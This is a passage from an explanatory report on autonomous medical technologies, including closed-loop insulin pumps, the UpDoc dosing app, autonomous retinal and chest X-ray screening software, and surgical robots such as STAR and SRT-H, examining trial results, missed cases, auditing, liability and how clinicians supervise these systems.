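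The clinician mostly reviews what the system has already done. She prescribes it, adjusts the settings she can change, and examines the stored data at the next visit. In the iLet trial, staff telephoned on the first or second day and then saw patients at 2, 6, 10 and 13 weeks, which is more often than many clinics manage. In March, Beta Bionics (2026) added a feature to its clinic reports that flags frequent insulin pauses, rebound highs, prolonged high glucose and missed meal announcements.

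A clinician who sees high glucose after breakfast in a hybrid pump's data can change the morning insulin-to-carbohydrate ratio. When the patient uses an iLet, her review focuses more on the patient's habits than on the dose. She can lower the glucose target slightly, or ask whether the patient announces breakfast late or leaves infusion sets in too long.

### What clinicians gain and lose without settings

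Anne Peters, a diabetes specialist at the University of Southern California, said in Medscape's *FDA Clears iLet Bionic Pancreas Insulin Delivery System* that the iLet may let primary care providers use automated insulin delivery "without needing all sorts of support". Counting carbohydrates and adjusting doses take a good deal of numeracy, and patients who struggle with either could benefit most. The trial provides some evidence for her view, because HbA1c fell more in people who started with a higher level.

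Roy Beck, one of the trial's leaders, told Medscape that someone who keeps their HbA1c at 6.5% through constant adjustment would probably dislike the iLet "because the system is kind of taking over."

In their review, Lal and colleagues complain that commercial systems have a "one-size-fits-all" design, which makes them simple to use but hard to personalise, and that many of the algorithms are trade secrets. Dana Lewis, who co-wrote the review, works with OpenAPS, so the review is not neutral on this question. But the problem did arise in the iLet trial, where two children had prolonged high glucose although the device was giving the maximum insulin its algorithm allowed. Their clinicians could not raise the maximum, so they prescribed additional injections of a long-acting insulin. The pump had no record of that insulin and could respond only to its effect on glucose.

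Beta Bionics has since restored some choice with a new version of its algorithm, which lets the clinician pick one of three modes: the original, an "optimized" one, and a conservative one that corrects high glucose more gently. The company withdrew its first application in October after discussions with the FDA, planning to resubmit with more simulator data. The FDA has since cleared the algorithm, as RTTNews' *Beta Bionics' 3D Intelligence Algorithm Wins FDA Clearance* (2026) reported on 3 December. A hybrid pump still has far more settings, and the clinician must predict how each mode would behave in a given patient to choose among them.

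OpenAPS has the opposite problem, with more adjustable settings than any other system. Lal and colleagues concede that few specialists know how to tune it well. Clinicians get most of their training on automated insulin delivery from manufacturers, and that training seldom covers open-source systems, which also have no dedicated support line. A clinician whose patients all use devices like the iLet would get little practice in setting ratios, and might struggle to help a patient who has to go back to a manual pump or injections.

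### When the tubing or the sensor fails

If a cannula kinks or slips out, insulin stops reaching the patient and glucose rises. The algorithm then increases the dose, but the extra insulin doesn't arrive either. From the glucose readings alone, this can look much like a large meal that nobody entered into the system, but the patient knows whether they have eaten.

Infusion-set failures are common. They caused nearly all of the 214 high-glucose events in the iLet group, or roughly one event per participant in three months. The standard-care group had only two recorded events, but the comparison is unfair because the protocol required staff to report infusion-set failures only for the iLet. Prolonged high glucose was less common with the iLet overall, and nobody in either group developed ketoacidosis. But Russell and colleagues had given the iLet users a blood glucose meter, a meter for ketones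 (the acids behind ketoacidosis) and written instructions for dealing with a failed set. The good safety record was therefore partly due to the patients and their training.

A patient whose infusion set fails usually has to replace it and may need to work out a dose of insulin and inject it by syringe. Someone whose pump has always calculated the dose may have no idea how much to take. In announcing a new sensor for the iLet pump, Senseonics and Beta Bionics (2026) claim that the pump makes "100% of insulin dosing decisions", but add in a footnote that the user "must be carb aware".

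Better hardware could detect some failures sooner. The twiist pump measures the volume of insulin in each small dose, and its manufacturer claims that it detects blockages up to nine times faster than other systems (Sequel and Dexcom, 2026). But this measurement would not detect insulin leaking onto the skin after it leaves the pump.

A missing sensor reading is easier for a pump to handle than a false one. When the iLet loses its sensor signal, it continues the basal pattern it has learned, still gives doses for announced meals, and makes corrections only from finger-prick readings the patient enters. In the trial, sensor data were available for only 90% of the time the device was in use. A false reading triggers no such fallback if it looks plausible. If the sensor reads 250 when the true level is 100, the pump may give insulin the patient does not need. An adult may feel shaky and check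 with a finger-prick, but a sleeping child relies on a parent who has no reason to wake up. The clinician might find the episode in the data weeks later, if a recorded finger-prick result contradicts the sensor.

The loop can also be off. In the dialysis trial, the one severe low during the closed-loop period happened while the algorithm was not running. A single case proves little, but time in range does not measure how well patients manage periods when the loop is off.

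In their review, Lal and colleagues note that acute complications with automated insulin systems have been reported outside trials, both to MAUDE, the FDA's database of device problems, and to its European counterpart, EUDAMED. These reports can't show how common the complications are, because the databases don't count the people who used a device without trouble. The review also mentions concern that ketoacidosis may be more common with automated systems than with a sensor and an unautomated pump. Continuous ketone sensors might give earlier warning, but nobody has yet validated them for routine use.

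### UpDoc, a conversation around a fixed protocol

UpDoc, an app for adults with type 2 diabetes, keeps the settings that the iLet removed. The clinician writes the dosing rule, the software applies it, and the patient takes the insulin. The FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* database lists the app as a drug dose calculator, cleared on 23 December 2025 under the number K253281.

The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* describes a system in which the clinician uses a web portal to choose the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the glucose targets and the algorithm for adjusting the dose. The clinician also sets safety protocols for non-emergency high or low glucose. The patient reports glucose, meals, symptoms and doses taken by voice, text or manual entry. A cloud service then uses the chosen algorithm to compute the next instruction.

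The decision summary refers to a "Conversation Service" but never to a language model. That term comes from the company, UpDoc, which announced the clearance in June 2026 as the first for software with patient-facing language models. The law firm McGuireWoods attributes the claim of being first to UpDoc. *The FDA Cleared Its First Patient Facing LLM*, from the law firm Steptoe, explains that the language model handles the conversation while a locked, deterministic algorithm sets the dose, so the same inputs always produce the same instruction. Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* reaches a similar conclusion from the FDA summary and one of UpDoc's patents.

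The FDA based its decision on software documentation and on tests of whether patients and clinicians could use the app safely. The clinical studies section of the summary reads "Not applicable." According to DHInsights, a randomised trial of the underlying technology, published in *JAMA Network Open* in 2023, found that patients reached their optimal insulin dose faster, took their insulin more reliably and had better glucose control than with standard care. The company was founded three months after that trial, so the trial presumably tested an earlier version.

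The FDA also approved a plan for future changes that UpDoc can make without a new application. UpDoc can raise the maximum dose clinicians can configure, add languages, and add mealtime dosing features, provided the dosing logic stays deterministic. Imported data must match manually entered values exactly.

A fixed algorithm limits what the language model can do to the dose, but the dose can still be wrong if the inputs are wrong. If a patient says that their glucose is 115 and the software records 150, the algorithm will apply the clinician's rule correctly to the wrong number. The patient might catch the mistake if the app reads the number back, but the clinician would see 150 in her portal and have no reason to question it. The app also accepts readings sent by Bluetooth from a glucose meter, which would avoid this error, but it would still rely on the patient to report how much insulin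 they had taken.

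## Retinal and chest X-ray software that reports without a reader

Software now reports some retinal photographs and chest X-rays as healthy without a specialist looking at them. IDx-DR, sold in the United States, examines photographs of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, for damage caused by diabetes. ChestLink, sold in Europe, reports chest X-rays that it classifies as normal. A wrong insulin dose usually shows up in the patient's glucose readings within hours, but if either of these products wrongly clears a patient, the mistake may not come to light for years, by which time the patient may have lost some sight or have an advanced cancer. These patients most need a supervisor, but no specialist has any reason to look at them.

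### From camera to result

Diabetes can damage the small blood vessels of the retina, a condition called diabetic retinopathy. Treatment works best early, but fewer than half of patients with diabetes have their eyes examined as often as guidelines recommend, according to Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018), in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*. IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore, lets primary care clinics test for the condition themselves. In April 2018 it became the first autonomous diagnostic AI the FDA had authorised in any field of medicine.

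A clinic staff member photographs each eye twice, once centred on the optic nerve and once on the point of sharpest vision. Within seconds, one algorithm checks whether the four pictures show the right area and are sharp and well exposed. If the pictures fail this check, she tries again. After three failed attempts, she uses drops to widen the patient's pupils and can make up to three more attempts.

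Once the pictures pass, another algorithm searches them for signs of retinopathy, such as tiny bulges in the blood vessels, bleeding and fatty deposits. It combines these into one result for the patient, either "more than mild" retinopathy or not. Swelling at the centre of the retina also counts as more than mild. The software sends the result directly to the patient's health record, according to *Determinants for scalable adoption of autonomous AI*.

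A patient with a positive result goes to an eye specialist, and one with a negative result normally has another test a year later. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*, a review, therefore describes the software as screening patients for referral, not as making a final diagnosis. That description is accurate for positive results, but a negative result from the software is final until the next test.

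### The pivotal trial

In 2017, Abràmoff and colleagues enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no known retinopathy at ten US primary care sites. Staff at the sites, none of whom had photographed an eye before, took the pictures after four hours of training. Certified photographers then took wider, stereoscopic pictures of the same eyes and a scan of retinal thickness. Three expert readers at a centre in Wisconsin graded the photographs by majority vote without seeing the software's results.

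Sensitivity is the share of people with a disease who test positive, and specificity is the share of people without it who test negative.

| Outcome | Result | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 87.2% | 81.8–91.2% |
| Specificity | 90.7% | 88.3–92.7% |
| Patients with usable images | 96.1% (819 of 852) | 94.6–97.3% |
| Sensitivity for sight-threatening disease | 97.4% (37 of 38) | 86.2–99.9% |

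The paper reports that sensitivity exceeded a target of 85%, but the trial formally tested only whether it exceeded 75%, and the confidence interval includes values below 85%. IDx, the manufacturer, funded the trial.

The software missed 25 of 198 people with more than mild retinopathy, but only one of the 25 had photographs showing sight-threatening disease. The retinal scans showed swelling at the centre of the retina in 19 people. The software missed 3 of these 19, and the readers had identified only 6 of them from the photographs. Abràmoff and colleagues cite studies in which ophthalmologists looking directly into the eye detected only 33% to 73% of retinopathy.

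However, an ophthalmologist might notice other diseases, which IDx-DR is not designed to detect. In the trial, the software gave a negative result to 6 of the 11 people who had an enlarged hollow in the optic nerve, which can be a sign of glaucoma, and to 13 of the 26 who had possible signs of macular degeneration.

### What happens to 1,000 patients

Partway through the trial, the investigators recruited extra people with poorly controlled diabetes to obtain enough cases. Of the other 500 patients, 97 had more than mild retinopathy, so 20% is a reasonable disease rate for a worked example. A clinic whose patients already have regular eye tests would probably have a lower rate, perhaps 10%. The table applies the trial's sensitivity and specificity to 1,000 patients with usable pictures.

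| | 20% have the disease | 10% have the disease |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease | 200 | 100 |
| Detected | 174 | 87 |
| Missed | 26 | 13 |
| False alarms | 74 | 84 |
| Correctly cleared | 726 | 816 |
| Referred to a specialist | 248 | 171 |
| Not referred | 752 | 829 |
| Missed cases among those not referred | 3.5% | 1.6% |

At the 20% rate, a specialist examines 248 people and immediately finds that 74 of them did not need to come. For those 74, the error meant little more than an unnecessary appointment. The 26 missed cases are among the 752 people who went home, so neither the specialist nor anyone else learns of them.

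She would be slow to notice if the software got worse. If its sensitivity fell to 70%, it would miss 60 people instead of 26. To her, that would look like a slightly quieter month, with 214 patients instead of 248 and a slightly higher proportion of false alarms.

Some patients get no result because their pictures never pass the quality check. To obtain 1,000 results, the clinic would have to photograph about 1,040 people, including about 40 such patients. In the trial, 10 of the 33 patients without a result had more than mild retinopathy, which suggests about 12 cases among the 40. A clinic that records "insufficient quality" as "nothing found" would miss all of these cases.

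### Results outside the trial

Accuracy in routine care depends heavily on how the graders define disease. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management*, a 2025 review, describes a test of IDx-DR on images from a Dutch diabetes service. Sensitivity for retinopathy needing referral was 91% under one set of grading criteria and 68% under another. For sight-threatening disease, it was about 62 to 64%, far below the figure in the American trial.

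Under the stricter comparison, 97% of the negative results were correct, even though the software had missed about a third of the cases. Most people with diabetes don't have retinopathy that needs referral, so even a poor test would be right about most of the people it cleared. High accuracy among negative results is therefore not proof that the software misses few cases.

The best argument for autonomous screening is that more people get tested. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* (2026) cites a randomised trial called ACCESS, in which autonomous AI raised the share of young people with diabetes who completed screening to 100%. Suppose 200 people have retinopathy and only half of them go to a specialist. Even a perfect specialist would find only 100 cases, whereas software with 87% sensitivity would find 174 if everyone took the test. However, the benefit depends on those 174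 people then seeing a specialist and being treated. The FDA also authorised IDx-DR only for adults aged 22 and over, so the device's trial accuracy figures may not hold for teenagers.

IDx-DR's competitors now include EyeArt, which the FDA cleared in 2020, and AEYE-DS, which can use a handheld camera. *Artificial Intelligence in Predicting Systemic Complications From Retinal Findings*, a 2026 review, reports a sensitivity of about 96% and a specificity of 88% for EyeArt. For AEYE-DS, it reports a sensitivity of 92 to 93%, a specificity of 89 to 94%, and a result for over 99% of patients. Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues evaluated AEYE-DS in three prospective studies with more than 1,200 patients in *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (2026). Several of these researchers work for its manufacturer. The trials of these products enrolled different patients,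 so their figures don't establish which product is best.

### ChestLink and the X-rays it clears

IDx-DR gives nearly every patient a positive or negative result. ChestLink, from the Lithuanian company Oxipit, finalises a report only when it rates an X-ray as normal with high confidence. It sends all other X-rays to a radiologist, including those it can't classify confidently. Sectra's current product page, *Oxipit CXR Autonomous AI*, describes normal studies as "reported and signed off automatically, without a radiologist read".

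According to the Finnish study *Using artificial intelligence to detect chest X-rays with no significant findings* (2022), the software can clear only X-rays of standing adults, taken with the beam passing from back to front. This rules out most patients too ill to stand. Oxipit begins each installation by running the software on the hospital's past X-rays and comparing the results with the radiologists' reports. Sectra, which now owns the product, recommends the fully autonomous version for sites that already use a semi-autonomous one.

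In *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI*, Plesner, Müller and colleagues tested a commercial tool on X-rays from four Danish hospitals. The radiology news site AuntMinnie identifies the tool as ChestLink. Finnish researchers used films from primary care in Oulu, and Oxipit (2022) summarised their results in a press release. A British group compared ChestLink with routine reports, according to *Study validates commercial AI for autonomous chest x-ray reporting*, AuntMinnie's preview of a 2024 conference talk. All three studies used existing films, so no patient's care depended on the software.

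| Study | X-rays | Share of normal X-rays cleared | Missed findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | 1,529 | 28.0% (120 of 429) | 10 of 1,100 abnormal films, including 1 of 617 critical ones |
| Finland | 10,000 | 36.4% | 0.2% of abnormal films, none critical |
| United Kingdom | 82,761 | 26.5% (9,821 of 37,048) | 426 disagreements with clinicians, 15 of them clinically significant |

The Danish software outperformed the hospitals' original reports, which had identified only 72.3% of the abnormal films and 93.5% of the critical ones, but the comparison favoured the software. It could pass any doubtful film to a radiologist, and did so with more than nine out of ten, while the radiologists had to reach a conclusion on every film. The radiologists may also have deliberately left out old or trivial findings.

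Despite the software's 99.1% sensitivity, 10 of the 130 films it cleared, or one in 13, had some abnormality. Only one of these misses was critical, a faint shadow suggesting pneumonia, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *Autonomous AI Shows Nearly 27 Percent Higher Sensitivity than Radiology Reports*.

The 15 significant disagreements in the British study come to about one for every 650 films cleared, which is reassuring. But the researchers used the clinicians' reports as the standard, so disease that both the clinician and the software missed counted as agreement. If disease is missed as often in British reports as it was in the Danish ones, the true number of misses could be considerably higher.

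The severity of errors matters as well as their number. In a later study, reported in AuntMinnie's *Can AI help rule out ‘unremarkable’ chest x-rays?*, Plesner found that an AI tool's mistakes were on average potentially more serious for the patient than radiologists'. He thought this was likely because radiologists take the patient's symptoms and history into account. He also wanted a prospective trial before hospitals adopted the tool widely.

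### How much work it saves

Oxipit claims that ChestLink can automate 15 to 40% of daily reporting. The Danish hospitals would have saved much less, because the software correctly cleared only 7.8% of all films. Among outpatients the share was 11.6% (RSNA, 2023), and the British figures work out at about 12%. Hospital patients are often ill and so have fewer normal films to clear, so the software should save more in a clinic that does routine check-ups. AuntMinnieEurope's *Oxipit secures Lithuanian ChestLink contract* describes one such customer, a clinic in Kaunas that takes 110,000 chest X-rays a year.

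Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues (2026) reviewed 11 studies of various products in *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* and concluded that the technology is ready for clinical use. Pooled sensitivity was 97.8%, and on average the software removed 42.3% of films from the radiologist's list. But only two of the studies were prospective, and the share of films removed means little without the miss rate. In one Indian study, the software cleared 99.8% of about a million films but missed a third of the abnormal ones.

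The only large study under real-world conditions came from Vasilev's own group in Moscow, whose software removed 54.8% of films. The review lists no false alarms among that study's 575,549 films, which is hard to believe of any screening test. The review may have counted every film that went to a radiologist as abnormal.

### Where hospitals can use it

ChestLink has CE Class IIb certification, a European safety certification that allows its manufacturer, Oxipit, to sell it throughout the European Economic Area. Sectra (2026), a Swedish medical imaging company, completed its purchase of Oxipit in April and is seeking approval in other markets. Sectra's announcements don't include the number of hospitals that run ChestLink without a reader, and certification is a poor measure of how common the practice is.

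British hospitals cannot legally let software report chest X-rays on its own. Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026) explain in *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* that the country's radiation regulations require a human to sign off every report. There is considerable pressure to change this because about 330,000 X-rays in the UK have waited more than 30 days for a report. In a survey the paper cites, 80% of respondents supported AI in radiology but only 5% supported autonomous AI.

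Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, said this year that AI could replace "a great deal of radiologists" if regulators allowed it. His example was breast screening, in which a radiologist would see only the images that AI had flagged. A radiologist quoted in Futurism's *America's Largest Hospital System Ready to Start Replacing Radiologists With AI* replied that AI-only readings would immediately harm patients. Neither prediction is much evidence about ChestLink, which handles a different kind of image and leaves most films to radiologists.

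### Checking the patients the software cleared

Nobody normally reviews the cases the software misses, so a supervisor has to look for them. Nash and colleagues suggest that radiologists report a random selection of the films that AI has classified as normal. The sample must be random because doctors who recheck only the patients who complain will find few early cases.

The sample must also be large enough. Suppose an eye specialist re-examines 300 randomly chosen patients with negative results from a clinic where 20% of patients have retinopathy. She should find about 10 missed cases if the software performs as it did in the trial, and about 23 if its sensitivity has fallen to 70%. With only 100 patients, she would expect three or four missed cases if performance were unchanged and eight if sensitivity had fallen, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

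Having an auditor recheck the clinic's own photographs would be cheaper than re-examining patients, but it would reveal fewer misses because some disease lies outside the picture. In an earlier laboratory study, experts graded the same pictures that an almost identical version of the software analysed, and the software's sensitivity was 97%. In the trial it was 87%. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute the drop partly to the trial's reference photographs, which covered more than twice as much of the retina as the software's pictures.

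Serious misses on chest X-rays are much rarer, so auditing for them takes more work. At the British rate, a random sample would need about 2,000 cleared films to have a 95% chance of including even one clinically significant miss. A hospital that cleared 10,000 films a year would have to reread a fifth of them. It could instead reread a smaller sample and also check whether patients with cleared films were later diagnosed with cancer. Rereading also lets radiologists keep seeing normal films. If they see only difficult ones, they may lose their sense of what a normal film looks like, and trainees may never acquire it.

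The supervisor of a retinal clinic also needs to watch image quality. In the trial, 64.7% of participants had usable pictures at the first attempt and 23.6% needed eye drops. If a site starts to need many more retries than this, the cause may be a dirty lens, a poorly trained photographer or older patients with more cataracts. Patients who never get a usable picture should go to a specialist.

Finally, someone has to keep the software within its operating conditions. The FDA authorised IDx-DR for adults with diabetes and no previous diagnosis of retinopathy, and the trial excluded people with blurred vision, floaters or persistent vision loss. The camera is also one of these conditions. When the manufacturer, now called Digital Diagnostics, adapted its software to a handheld camera that takes one picture per eye, it ran a new study at eight clinics, described in *Mitigation of AI adoption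 bias through an improved autonomous AI system*.

### Who answers for a missed case

A doctor who never sees the photographs has little chance of catching a misreading. The manufacturer of IDx-DR accepts liability for the software's errors in its contracts with clinics, which *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* calls an "innovative but exceptional arrangement". The American Medical Association's policy on AI similarly holds that developers of autonomous clinical systems must accept liability for system failures and misdiagnoses. The developer knows the system's weaknesses best and can insure against them.

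A test with 87% sensitivity misses 13% of cases even when it works as designed, and a patient may not discover the miss until years later. The wording of the contract would determine whether the developer has promised to pay for these expected misses or only for malfunctions.

Many other products leave responsibility with the user. Nash and colleagues note that the instructions for radiology AI usually make the health professional responsible for every resulting decision, which is hard to apply when no professional takes part. In Britain, people disagree about whether the manufacturer or the hospital that installed an autonomous system should be responsible for its errors, and no established framework settles the question.

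Even if the developer pays for misreadings, the clinician who orders the test still has work that the software cannot do. She has to choose suitable patients, make sure that someone acts on a positive or unusable result, and explain that a negative retinal result does not rule out glaucoma. She must also consider the patient's symptoms and history alongside the report. A lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss may need a CT scan even if the software correctly reports his chest X-ray as normal.

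## Surgical robots that carry out steps of an operation

A surgical robot can injure a blood vessel in under a second, whereas software that wrongly reports a chest X-ray as normal may not harm the patient for years. The surgeon is normally in the room and ready to step in, but some of the robot's movements finish before anyone could react. Most surgical robots avoid this problem because the surgeon controls every movement. A few already mill bone or harvest hair follicles by themselves, and researchers have built others that sew bowel or remove an appendix in animals.

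### Robots in use

Lee, Baker and colleagues (2024), in *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots*, screened 37,981 records from the FDA's databases and found 49 surgical robots cleared between 2015 and 2023. They graded each robot on their Levels of Autonomy in Surgical Robotics (LASR) scale, which builds on Yang's levels and adds more detail about the surgeon's role.

| LASR level | What the robot does | What the surgeon does | Robots |
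|---|---|---|---|
| 1, robot assistance | Filters tremor, guides or restricts movement | Controls every movement directly and continuously | 42 |
| 2, task autonomy | Carries out a preprogrammed action | Chooses the action and supplies the information it needs | 4 |
| 3, conditional autonomy | Proposes plans for the individual patient and carries out the approved one | Selects or revises a plan | 3 |
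| 4, high autonomy | Selects the best plan, carries it out and makes minor changes on the way | Approves the plan and supervises | 0 |
| 5, full autonomy | Plans and performs the whole procedure without approval | May step in but never has to | 0 |

Level 0 on this scale covers operations without a robot. Remote-controlled machines such as the da Vinci therefore count as Level 1, although Yang put them at Level 0.

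The three robots at Level 3 do narrow jobs. The ARTAS iX harvests hair follicles for transplants, the iSR'obot Mona Lisa positions a needle guide for prostate biopsies, and the TSolution One mills bone for knee and hip replacements. The TSolution One's software designs a plan for the patient's anatomy, and the surgeon can revise the plan and must approve it. Gumbs and colleagues write that with robots of this kind, the surgeon also registers the anatomy, which means matching the plan to the position of the bone on the table. The TSolution One then cuts while the surgeon watches the monitor and the cutting tool.

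Bone suits surgical robots that follow a plan made before the operation, because it is rigid. A thigh bone has the same shape on the operating table as it had in the scanner, so the plan still fits. Bowel is harder to plan for because it changes shape whenever someone touches it.

The count has some limits. Lee and colleagues graded each robot by its most autonomous feature, so Level 2 includes both the Senhance, whose listed features include automated camera control, and the AquaBeam, which cuts away prostate tissue with a jet of water. One researcher did all the screening. The review counted robot models rather than operations, so it doesn't measure how often robots act by themselves in practice. *Artificial Intelligence in Oncologic Thoracic Surgery*, a 2026 review, misreports the result by describing the Level 3 robots as capable of tasks such as suturing, but none of the three does any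 suturing.

Since 2015 the FDA has preferred the term "robotically-assisted surgical devices" because, it says, the surgeon directly and continuously controls all such machines. That description doesn't easily fit a robot that mills bone while the surgeon watches. Only 19 of the 49 robots, including all three at Level 3, had clinical test data in their records.

More automation has arrived since the review's search ended in December 2023. Axel Krieger, an engineer at Johns Hopkins University who builds surgical robots, said in Science Friday's *A Robot Performed Surgery All By Itself* (2025) that the FDA had recently approved a camera system that follows an operation by itself. The surgical instruments do not move autonomously. Robots that handle soft tissue by themselves are mostly still in the laboratory, and work on two of them shows in some detail what their supervisors had to do.

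### STAR, which sews bowel

After removing a piece of bowel, a surgeon has to sew the two cut ends together. Stitches that are too far apart or too shallow can let the contents leak into the abdomen. In *Autonomous Robotic Laparoscopic Surgery for Intestinal Anastomosis*, Saeidi, Opfermann and colleagues (2022) used the Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot (STAR) to do this stitching through small openings in the abdomen.

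A surgeon suspends the two ends of bowel from stay sutures and attaches fluorescent markers to the corners. When the supervisor requests a plan, STAR waits for the pause between breaths, when the tissue is still, and maps the tissue's surface in three dimensions. It then offers two plans, one with evenly spaced stitches and one with extra stitches at the corners, where leaks are harder to prevent. Once the supervisor chooses one, the robot places the first stitch, waits for an assistant to clear the loose thread, and pulls the stitch tight. It checks the markers again before continuing. If any has moved more than 3 millimetres, it recommends a new plan, which the supervisor must also approve.

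STAR cannot detect whether a stitch has caught both layers of bowel. The supervisor has to spot a missed stitch on 2D video, shift the robot's position slightly and have it try again.

Saeidi and colleagues compared the number of these corrections with the number of times surgeons put a needle into the tissue and immediately pulled it out, either in ordinary keyhole surgery or with a da Vinci robot.

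| | Joins completed | Stitches | Corrections per stitch | Mean time, minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial bowel, STAR | 5 | 118 | 0.17 | 55 |
| Artificial bowel, keyhole surgery by hand | 4 | 111 | 1.03 | 51 |
| Artificial bowel, surgeon with da Vinci | 4 | 139 | 0.44 | 32 |
| Live pigs, STAR | 4 | 86 | 0.34 | 62 |
| Live pig, keyhole surgery by hand | 1 | 21 | 0.43 | 26 |

On artificial bowel, STAR needed far fewer corrections than the surgeons and spaced its stitches more evenly. The corrections are not quite equivalent, though, because a surgeon who pulls a needle back out has noticed her own mistake, while someone else had to notice the problem for each of STAR's 20 corrections.

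The paper's claim that STAR completed more than 83% of the suturing autonomously is based on tests in artificial bowel. In the live pigs, a person adjusted 29 of the 86 stitches, so the robot placed only 66% without help. The share needing adjustment ranged from 4 of 24 in one pig to 11 of 24 in another. Swollen tissue sometimes did not fit into the robot's jaws, and the tool flexed where it passed through the abdominal wall.

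In the pig operations, the researchers also had the supervisor fine-tune the robot's position before the first stitch and approve the firing of the needle, for safety. This put her "in the loop", whereas she had been closer to "on the loop" for the artificial bowel.

A week later, Saeidi and colleagues removed the healed joins and inflated them to a maximum of 1.2 pounds per square inch. The hand-sewn join and two of STAR's held at that pressure, but STAR's other two gave way at 0.23 and 0.12. The researchers conclude that STAR could match expert surgeons on leaks. That is generous given these figures, though a trial comparing four joins with one could not have shown a difference either way. The findings on artificial bowel are more convincing because they come from several surgeons and hundreds of stitches.

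### SRT-H, which clips and cuts

STAR follows rules that engineers wrote for one task. The Surgical Robot Transformer-Hierarchy (SRT-H), from a group that again included Krieger, learned by imitating people. Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested it on part of a gallbladder removal, using gallbladders from dead pigs. The robot had to put three clips on the artery and three on the bile duct, then cut each tube between the clips.

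The system has two parts. According to *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, a summary of the research, the upper part processes the five latest camera frames every 3 seconds and produces an instruction in words, such as "grab gallbladder". If it judges that the robot has gone slightly wrong, it issues a correction instead, such as moving the right arm to the right. The lower part turns each instruction or correction into about two seconds of movement.

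SRT-H learned from recordings of people operating a da Vinci on 34 pig gallbladders. The dataset, which the researchers have since published as *ImitateCholec*, contains more than 18,000 demonstrations. In some, the person collecting the data began by deliberately missing a grasp or misaligning the gripper, then recovered, so that the robot would learn to recover from mistakes.

In *SRT-H* (2025), a robot completed all 17 steps on each of eight gallbladders it had not seen before, with no human correction. People still loaded the clips and changed the tools, as a surgical nurse would. The robot made mistakes but corrected them itself. In one video on the project's page, the clip applier moves toward both tubes at once before the system's higher-level part redirects it to one. In others, the tool overshoots or fails to grip the gallbladder on the first attempt.

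Eight successes out of eight is a small sample. A system that failed one operation in five would still have about a one in six chance of completing eight in a row. Longer procedures also give a robot more chances to fail. If it completed each step 99% of the time, it would get through all 17 in only 84% of operations, so it must be able to recover from small errors. The upper part of the system recognised whether a correction was needed with 95% accuracy but chose the right correction only 70% of the time. A wrong choice may not matter while the robot is lining up a clip, because the system can try again three seconds later, but it would matter a great deal if the blades had already closed on the wrong tube.

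SRT-H was tested on dead tissue, which doesn't bleed or move with breathing. The researchers added red dye to simulate blood, and the robot still performed well. Krieger told Science Friday that the next step was to operate on live pigs. STAR needed twice as many corrections per stitch in live animals as in artificial bowel, and SRT-H's performance could drop similarly.

A person can also direct SRT-H by speaking. The Robot Report gives the examples "grab the gallbladder head" and "move the left arm a bit to the left", and reports that the robot learns from such corrections. Speaking is a natural way for a surgeon to supervise because she already talks to assistants like this, but it is slow. The second command takes a couple of seconds to say, which is fast enough to correct a gripper that is slightly too far to the right but too slow to stop a closing blade. Nobody had to intervene in the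 eight tests, so they provide no evidence on how well a supervisor would have caught a serious mistake.

### CyberKnife, on paper and in the control room

The CyberKnife, a robot that treats tumours with radiation, has been in use since 1994. Lee and colleagues left it out of their review because it does not cut. Its robotic arm moves around the patient and delivers narrow beams from up to 120 positions. During treatment, cameras and X-ray images track the tumour, and the arm follows it as the patient breathes.

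Dahlin (2023), in *And say the AI responded?*, reports that one classification puts the CyberKnife just below the highest level of autonomy. By definition, a robot at the CyberKnife's level carries out a complete procedure from a plan that people have approved. The human can only stop it in an emergency, and the robot must be able to finish even if the human does not respond to a request for help.

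Dahlin, a sociologist, spent time with the staff who run the machine in a teaching hospital and found that they do much more than operate it. One medical physicist can take several days to prepare a treatment plan. He enters the dose he wants and the tissues to spare, and the software calculates the beams. If the proposed plan sends radiation through a sensitive organ, he draws a false outline of the tumour that leaves out the difficult part, and the software produces a new plan.

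Two radiotherapists then run the treatment from a control room. They decide how often the machine takes X-ray images, watch the patient on closed-circuit television and can pause the treatment. They also correct the robot's errors, a task the official definition does not account for. One of them, Anna, explained that the robot can mistake a scar for a lesion and start to aim at the scar. When this happens, she uses the mouse to drag the live image back over the matching part of the planned one.

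John objected to calling the CyberKnife "autonomous", telling Dahlin that it "does not do anything on its own". But he also described it as considering the options and finding a solution, and he could not have calculated the beams himself. He had never heard of it making a significant mistake, although Anna sometimes had to steer it away from a scar.

Dahlin does not report how often Anna made such corrections, and bases the account on guided visits and a few members of staff. The account still shows that the definition leaves out part of the supervisor's job. It also shows two weaknesses in the supervision. Anna does not check the plan she receives from John ("I just run it"), so nobody supervises the treatment from beginning to end. And because radiation is invisible, she can judge the robot's aim only from images the robot itself takes. If those images were wrong but plausible, she would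 have little to compare them with.

### How far a tool travels before anyone reacts

To stop a robot in time, a supervisor has to notice that something is wrong, decide to intervene and press a button. Suppose, for illustration, that this takes 1.5 seconds. In that time, a tool moving at 5 millimetres per second, which is slow enough to look careful, will travel 7.5 millimetres. The table also shows the distance for a slower and a faster tool, and how long all three tools would take to reach a blood vessel 2 millimetres away.

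| Tool speed | Distance in 1.5 seconds | Time to reach a vessel 2 mm away |
|---|---|---|
| 1 mm per second | 1.5 mm | 2 seconds |
| 5 mm per second | 7.5 mm | 0.4 seconds |
| 50 mm per second | 75 mm | 0.04 seconds |

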